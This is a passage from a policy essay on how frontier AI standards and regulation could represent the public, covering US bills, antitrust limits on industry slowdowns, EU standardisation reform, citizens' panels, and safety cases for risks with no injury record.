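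These rights are stronger than those the Frontier Model Forum offers, but companies have them too and can afford more lawyers. Window blind makers defeated the CPSC's rule partly because the agency had not let them check its accident data. A regulator that relies on confidential test results could face the same objection.

Under the July text, the regulator would set minimum requirements for company frameworks, which would also have to explain how the company uses widely accepted "national, international, and industry approaches". The Forum's reports could count as such approaches, as they could under SB 53. The largest developers would need an assessment from a licensed verification organisation. Each organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and the regulator would decide whether they were good enough. Panels of experts on particular risks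 could advise on licences.

The organisations would have to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, which would help to exclude a group like the fire marshals' association. But like the evaluators under the EU code, they would not represent the public, and they would have to make a judgement that is only partly technical. The text accepts a catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage:

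0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

On a simple reading, the model would pass if it brought its users and owners more than $100 million in benefits, even if none went to the people who would suffer the damage. Under the definition, it doesn't matter whether those people would agree.

Elected officials could provide some of the missing representation. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, could choose to receive companies' safety reports and help enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Consumer groups could then complain to an attorney general, but only after the regulator has written the rules.

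Under SAFE, the government would do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to an OpenAI policy blueprint, suggests that this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that requiring CAISI to assess models would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start.

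For now, the best chance to influence these proposals is before Congress votes. SAFE's sponsors were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" when they published their outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Companies are also taking part. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

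### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Frontier developers can probably share a method for testing models with little legal difficulty, but an agreement to delay their next models would limit what they sell. Good intentions might not protect them, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

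Standards committees have no general antitrust immunity either. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel interests had recruited 230 people to attend a fire safety association's meeting and vote against a proposal to approve plastic electrical conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to exempt Allied Tube from antitrust liability.

A 2004 act gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability, including lower damages if they notify the government of their work. To qualify, a body needs procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. The protection does not cover the companies on its committees. The Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify in its present form, so it has at least a modest legal reason to admit outsiders if it wants to write formal standards.

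On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, and executives can say similar things without one. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. Even a weak case could make company lawyers more cautious about safety talks.

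Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for such talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, since sharing test methods is much less risky than agreeing on a pause. The SAFE AI Act would avoid much of the problem by letting CAISI order a company to limit how fast its models gain capabilities, so the company would not need an agreement with its rivals.

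## Ways to represent the public in frontier AI standards

A harmonised standard may eventually replace the EU's code of practice for frontier AI. The EU is revising the regulation that governs how committees draft such standards, and campaigners, companies and standards bodies are arguing over reforms that could give the public more say.

### The revision of the Standardisation Regulation

The Commission published its proposal on 6 October 2026 as part of a package called the European Product Act. The package also covers the common framework for product laws and the checks that authorities make on goods, according to Ashton's *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The standards bodies asked for a separate act on standards in CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act*, and the Commission proposed one. The proposal goes to ministers in the Competitiveness Council,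 according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a copy of a Dutch government note. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a text.

Besides stronger duties on participation, the proposal includes measures to speed up standard-setting. Companies could rely on interim documents until a full standard is ready. The Commission could also bring in other standards organisations for urgent or highly specialised work, as EUbusiness reports, and frontier AI fits that description well. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that a new expert centre would steer strategy.

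Before the proposal came out, ECOS had warned about outside organisations. In *Complementary responses to the Public Consultation on the Revision of the regulation*, Aissani and Ruiz write on its behalf that some industry forums admit civil society only as observers. They want every organisation that writes a harmonised standard to give the Annex III organisations free, timely and effective access. Without this condition, a company forum might draft European rules for frontier AI under its own membership terms.

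In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS and two allied groups, which represent small firms, say the proposal seems to confine the funded organisations to standards the Commission has requested. For AI, that could involve them too late, because JTC 21 has taken much of its material from ISO and IEC. The groups also fear that free public access to standards will use up money that now pays for experts. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, repeats their call for stronger representation.

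Industry mostly wants standards finished faster. *From delay to delivery* (2025), by Orgalim, a federation of technology industries, puts the average time from drafting a request to citing the finished standard at 6.1 years. The committee's drafting takes only half of that. Orgalim proposes giving the Commission 9 to 12 months to draft a request and shortening the public enquiry from 12 weeks to eight. The shorter enquiry would save about 1% of the 6.1 years, but it would remove a third of the time a small organisation has to read a draft and win over national bodies. Speeding up the Commission's own stages would save much more time and do less harm to participation.

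| Organisation | Speed | Participation | Alternatives to harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | No fast-tracking at the expense of consensus | Stable EU funding and support from national governments | Last resort, with full involvement of stakeholders |
| ECOS | Strict deadlines, but keep the enquiry and formal vote | Veto rights or binding opinions | Acceptable after unjustified delay, with consultation first |
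| Orgalim | Shorter enquiry and votes; no penalties for late drafts | Open to all interested parties; tax incentives for companies and funding for small firms | Fallback only, until a standard is ready |
| CEN-CENELEC | Stable procedures for citing standards | Keep the partnership between the Commission and standards bodies | Harmonised standards should remain the preferred tool |

Consumer and industry groups both want political decisions to be made outside standards committees. According to Ashton, BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants an early quality check on draft laws and requests, partly to stop legislators from leaving political issues to the committees. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* summarises a similar demand from ANEC, a consumer group, that standards should follow political decisions.

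### Paying expert delegates

A public fund could pay a few specialists to follow one committee for years, draft text and consult the groups they speak for. ANEC and ECOS both want stable funding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) recommended supporting a wider range of civil society organisations and setting up a central hub to help them take part in developing AI standards.

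The evidence for paying delegates is fairly good. INTERNORM's inexperienced partners won real changes once a university paid for research and travel, and Germany's KAN has maintained a permanent staff on workplace safety since 1994. The cost would be small for this industry. At €60 an hour and 1,650 hours a year, five full-time experts would cost:

5 × 1,650 × €60 = €495,000

Ten frontier developers could pay for that with less than €50,000 each, plus a little for travel.

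Experts may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them, whether that is a company or the Commission. A compulsory levy would reduce this problem if a public authority collected it and companies had no say in hiring. Germany already funds KAN partly in this way. Grants that last as long as the committee's work would also help, since a funder could not easily punish a delegate for criticism halfway through.

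Funding helps less when a committee has no power over the decision that matters. INTERNORM's delegates could not undo choices ISO had made before they arrived, and five well-paid experts could not make OpenAI or Anthropic adopt a standard.

### Votes, vetoes and written answers

The Commission's consultation asked whether the Annex III organisations should get a vote. Aissani and Ruiz doubt that a vote would help much, because other interests would still outnumber these organisations. That is true if the aim is to pass a draft, but a few votes can matter more in blocking one. Under the IEC's one-quarter rule, nine of 34 countries can stop a draft. If consumers, workers and environmental groups each had a vote as well, it would take ten of 37 votes to stop a draft, but only seven would have to come from countries. Two drafts of ISO 45001 would have passed if just two opponents had changed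 sides, so three extra votes could decide a close ballot.

ECOS prefers veto rights or binding opinions, which it hopes would make companies negotiate more seriously. But one organisation could then hold up a standard for years while companies carry on with weaker practices. A committee would also find it hard to satisfy two veto holders that wanted opposite things, as environmental and fire safety groups might.

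Aissani and Ruiz also suggest giving these organisations a say when the Commission decides whether to cite a standard. This could work as a limited veto. If an organisation submitted an unfavourable opinion, the Commission would have to answer it publicly before it cited the standard. The Commission would still make the decision, so responsibility would stay with a public authority.

A duty for committees to answer comments in writing would be easier to introduce. American regulators have to respond to important comments on their proposed rules, while INTERNORM's comments often got a one-word reply. The duty would be more useful if committees also published the comments and their answers, so that researchers could check them, as they did for ISO's social responsibility guide.

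Companies could overload such a system because they can afford to send the most comments. Committees could deal with much of the volume by answering identical comments together. A committee could also reply politely to every comment and change nothing. That is harder to prevent, but allowing appeals to someone outside the committee would help, and a written refusal would at least give a regulator or government something specific to examine.

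### Publishing names, employers and minutes

Aissani and Ruiz want experts to disclose their affiliation, whom they represent and their own interests. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to disclose similar information and its minutes. The European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

In June 2026, EU legislators agreed a deal on common specifications, the Commission's own technical rules, in several product laws. The deal, which member states' representatives confirmed on 26 June (Council of the EU, 2026), encourages the Commission to publish details of any third parties that help draft these specifications. It is hard to see why the public should know who helped write a common specification but not who wrote a harmonised standard with much the same legal effect.

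Defenders of confidentiality say that people negotiate more frankly when their employers and rivals cannot read their remarks. This is a good reason to leave speakers' names out of minutes, but it does not justify hiding who the members are, who pays them, or which options the committee rejected and why. Frontier AI committees might also have to withhold details of tests that could help someone build a weapon, but they could usually still publish the result a model must achieve.

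Disclosure takes little effort and would make it much easier to spot one company with staff in seven national delegations, but it does not add anyone new to the committees. The Do Not Track talks failed even though outsiders could follow them in some detail.

### A public authority with the last word

Public-interest delegates have done best when an authority could reject or replace the industry's text. Congress and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission got the tougher safety test for dressers that parents had failed to win in committee. The European Commission kept ISO/IEC 42001 from becoming the quality management standard for the EU AI Act. By contrast, no authority could make websites obey Do Not Track.

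For frontier AI, companies or a committee could still supply drafts, but a regulator would have to approve them and could write its own rule once a deadline passed. ANEC wants the Commission to have a permanent team with legal, technical, consumer, accessibility and societal expertise to check harmonised standards. The team would replace the outside consultants who do this now. The Commission says its own staff will assess the AI standards, but ANEC's team would check standards on every subject.

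The regulatory fallback is more controversial. The June deal lets the Commission write common specifications without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort. It must then report on what else it tried, and the power expires after 48 months. Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, warns in its brief *Common Specifications* of unresolved copyright problems and of fragmentation if the EU extends the fallback before the wider reform. Orgalim adds that the Commission may be no faster than a committee, and that some participants might stall a standard because they would prefer the Commission's version.

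Orgalim's last point is fair, but a company would gain from stalling only if it expected the fallback to suit it better. A regulator could discourage stalling by publishing a strict draft early, as the CPSC did for dressers. The AI Act's own fallback puts little pressure on anyone while the Commission has no plans to use it.

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to write a good rule, or may fail to defend it in court, as the CPSC did with window blinds. A frontier AI regulator would need enough specialists, a legal right to company test results and a way for others to challenge the evidence it relied on. It should also be able to reject individual clauses, which the European Commission says it could not do with the code of practice.

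### The AI Act Advisory Forum

The AI Act gives the public a more modest route through its Advisory Forum. The forum's members must include industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academics, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission appoints members for two-year terms, which it can extend. CEN, CENELEC, ETSI and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, but no consumer organisation or trade union does.

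The forum meets at least twice a year and can write opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them. The Commission must consult the forum before requesting a standard or adopting common specifications under the act. Consultation that early could be valuable, since an advisory group largely settled the question of certification for ISO's social responsibility guide at the same stage.

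The Commission can ignore the forum's advice and still say that it consulted civil society. Publishing each opinion with a reasoned reply would make this harder. The forum did not exist when the Commission made its first AI request in 2023, so a future request for frontier AI standards would be a good chance to involve it early. The forum could ask for limits on what the committee may decide, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable. It is much less suited to checking the drafts that follow, because it meets only a few times a year.

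### Citizens' panels and surveys

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Surveys and online votes reach more people but give them less time to think. Several AI companies have tried such methods.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants could vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. This constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's own.

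They then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions. That model remained an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later trial in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult questions. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some of the passages they disagreed with, and declined or postponed other changes.

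Both trials demonstrably changed a company's rules, unlike many consultations. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use, and they didn't ask people in either trial how much risk of a catastrophe they would accept. People can also deliberate across borders. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots in small online groups.

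Governments can ask the public broader questions but may ask them too late. Belgium chose 60 people by lot for a panel on AI during its EU presidency in early 2024. The panel gave its recommendations to the government, but negotiators had already reached a political deal on the AI Act in December 2023.

Surveys can show what the public wants in general terms. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in Britain. About 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. This finding is useful to a legislator, but a standards committee cannot use it to decide what test result should stop a release.

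A public panel could consider which benefits would justify a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, or whether a company should release a model when its evaluators disagree. Critics may object that ordinary people cannot judge a biosecurity test, but the panel would not need to design one. Critics may also object that members will repeat what the organisers told them. To guard against this, independent organisers could let companies and their critics check the briefing material, and could give different groups different wording to see whether the answers change. A regulator would then have to respond to the panel before setting a limit, because otherwise the panel would probably have little more effect than Belgium's.

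### Who chose the advocates

ANEC speaks for European consumers, but they did not elect it and cannot vote its leaders out, and most have never heard of it. The current Standardisation Regulation requires the funded consumer organisation to be independent of industry and to have a mandate from national consumer groups in at least two-thirds of member states, or 18 of 27. ETUC has a stronger claim to represent workers because union members can choose their leaders, but most European workers do not belong to a union. Environmental groups speak partly for people not yet born, who cannot give anyone a mandate.

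A single seat for "civil society" would leave one delegate to decide whom to represent when members of the public disagree. Parents wanted window blinds without cords, for example, but some people with disabilities need a cord to open a blind. Frontier AI could divide people even more sharply. A patient may want a powerful medical model released quickly, while another person fears that the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

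An organisation can also speak for the public while serving someone else. American fire marshals argued for safer televisions with help from a lobbyist for the companies that made flame retardants. Some organisations that work on AI safety receive money from AI companies or their investors, so delegates should have to disclose such funding.

Being unelected is a weak reason to leave advocates out of standards committees, since the manufacturers' experts are unelected too. Advocates mainly contribute evidence and objections that other members have no commercial reason to raise. They do not need a mandate from every consumer to point out that a draft leaves out people who never bought the product.

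A vote or a veto requires more justification than a right to speak, so an organisation that wants either should be able to show who its members are, how it consulted them and who pays for its work. ISO applied some of these tests to NGOs on its social responsibility committee. Several delegates with different positions would represent the public better than one. Elected politicians have the best claim to decide how much risk to accept, and a citizens' panel can tell them what people think after hearing the arguments.

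### Risks with no injury record

The parents who campaigned for safer dressers could cite the deaths of about 200 children. Nobody can show a committee a comparable record of catastrophes caused by frontier AI, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the standard.

A clean record is also much less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each model has the same yearly probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of no catastrophe in *n* years of use, added up over all models, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

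(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If 30 models have each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, *p* could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. New models would appear long before then, with abilities the old ones lacked, so the record might not apply to them.

Environmental groups defeated the candle test partly by showing that candles very rarely set fire to televisions. AI companies could make a similar argument, that no frontier model has caused a catastrophe, but their evidence would be much weaker. The fire statistics covered millions of televisions over many years, whereas there are few frontier models and they change every few months.

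A committee would have to rely on reports of near misses and on tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack. Companies hold most of this evidence, although regulators and outside evaluators will get some of it. Public-interest delegates also need to see enough of it to question a proposed limit.

Standards could shift the burden of proof to developers by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. A frontier AI developer would have to show why the risk was acceptable, and delegates could challenge its assumptions without having to show that anyone had already been harmed. A company could still write a persuasive case about the wrong risks, so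 each case would need expert critics with time to read it.

Some of the evidence would be too dangerous to publish, but a few independent experts with security clearances could examine it and report their conclusions. The American court that approves secret surveillance is a partial precedent, because since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties. The experts could not tell the groups they represented everything they had seen, and they might grow too close to the agencies and companies they worked with. Fixed terms and published dissents would reduce that second risk. Without such experts, only companies and security officials would see the evidence.

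The people at risk also live in many countries that have no frontier developer to regulate. ANEC's mandate comes from European consumer groups, and an American senator answers to American voters. A trust fund like the one for ISO's social responsibility guide could pay for delegates from other countries and for translation, which many of the delegates who worked on that guide lacked. The United Nations set up a scientific panel of 40 AI experts in 2025, which could give delegates evidence that does not come from a developer. But the panel does not set requirements, and most governments have no power to stop a release in California.
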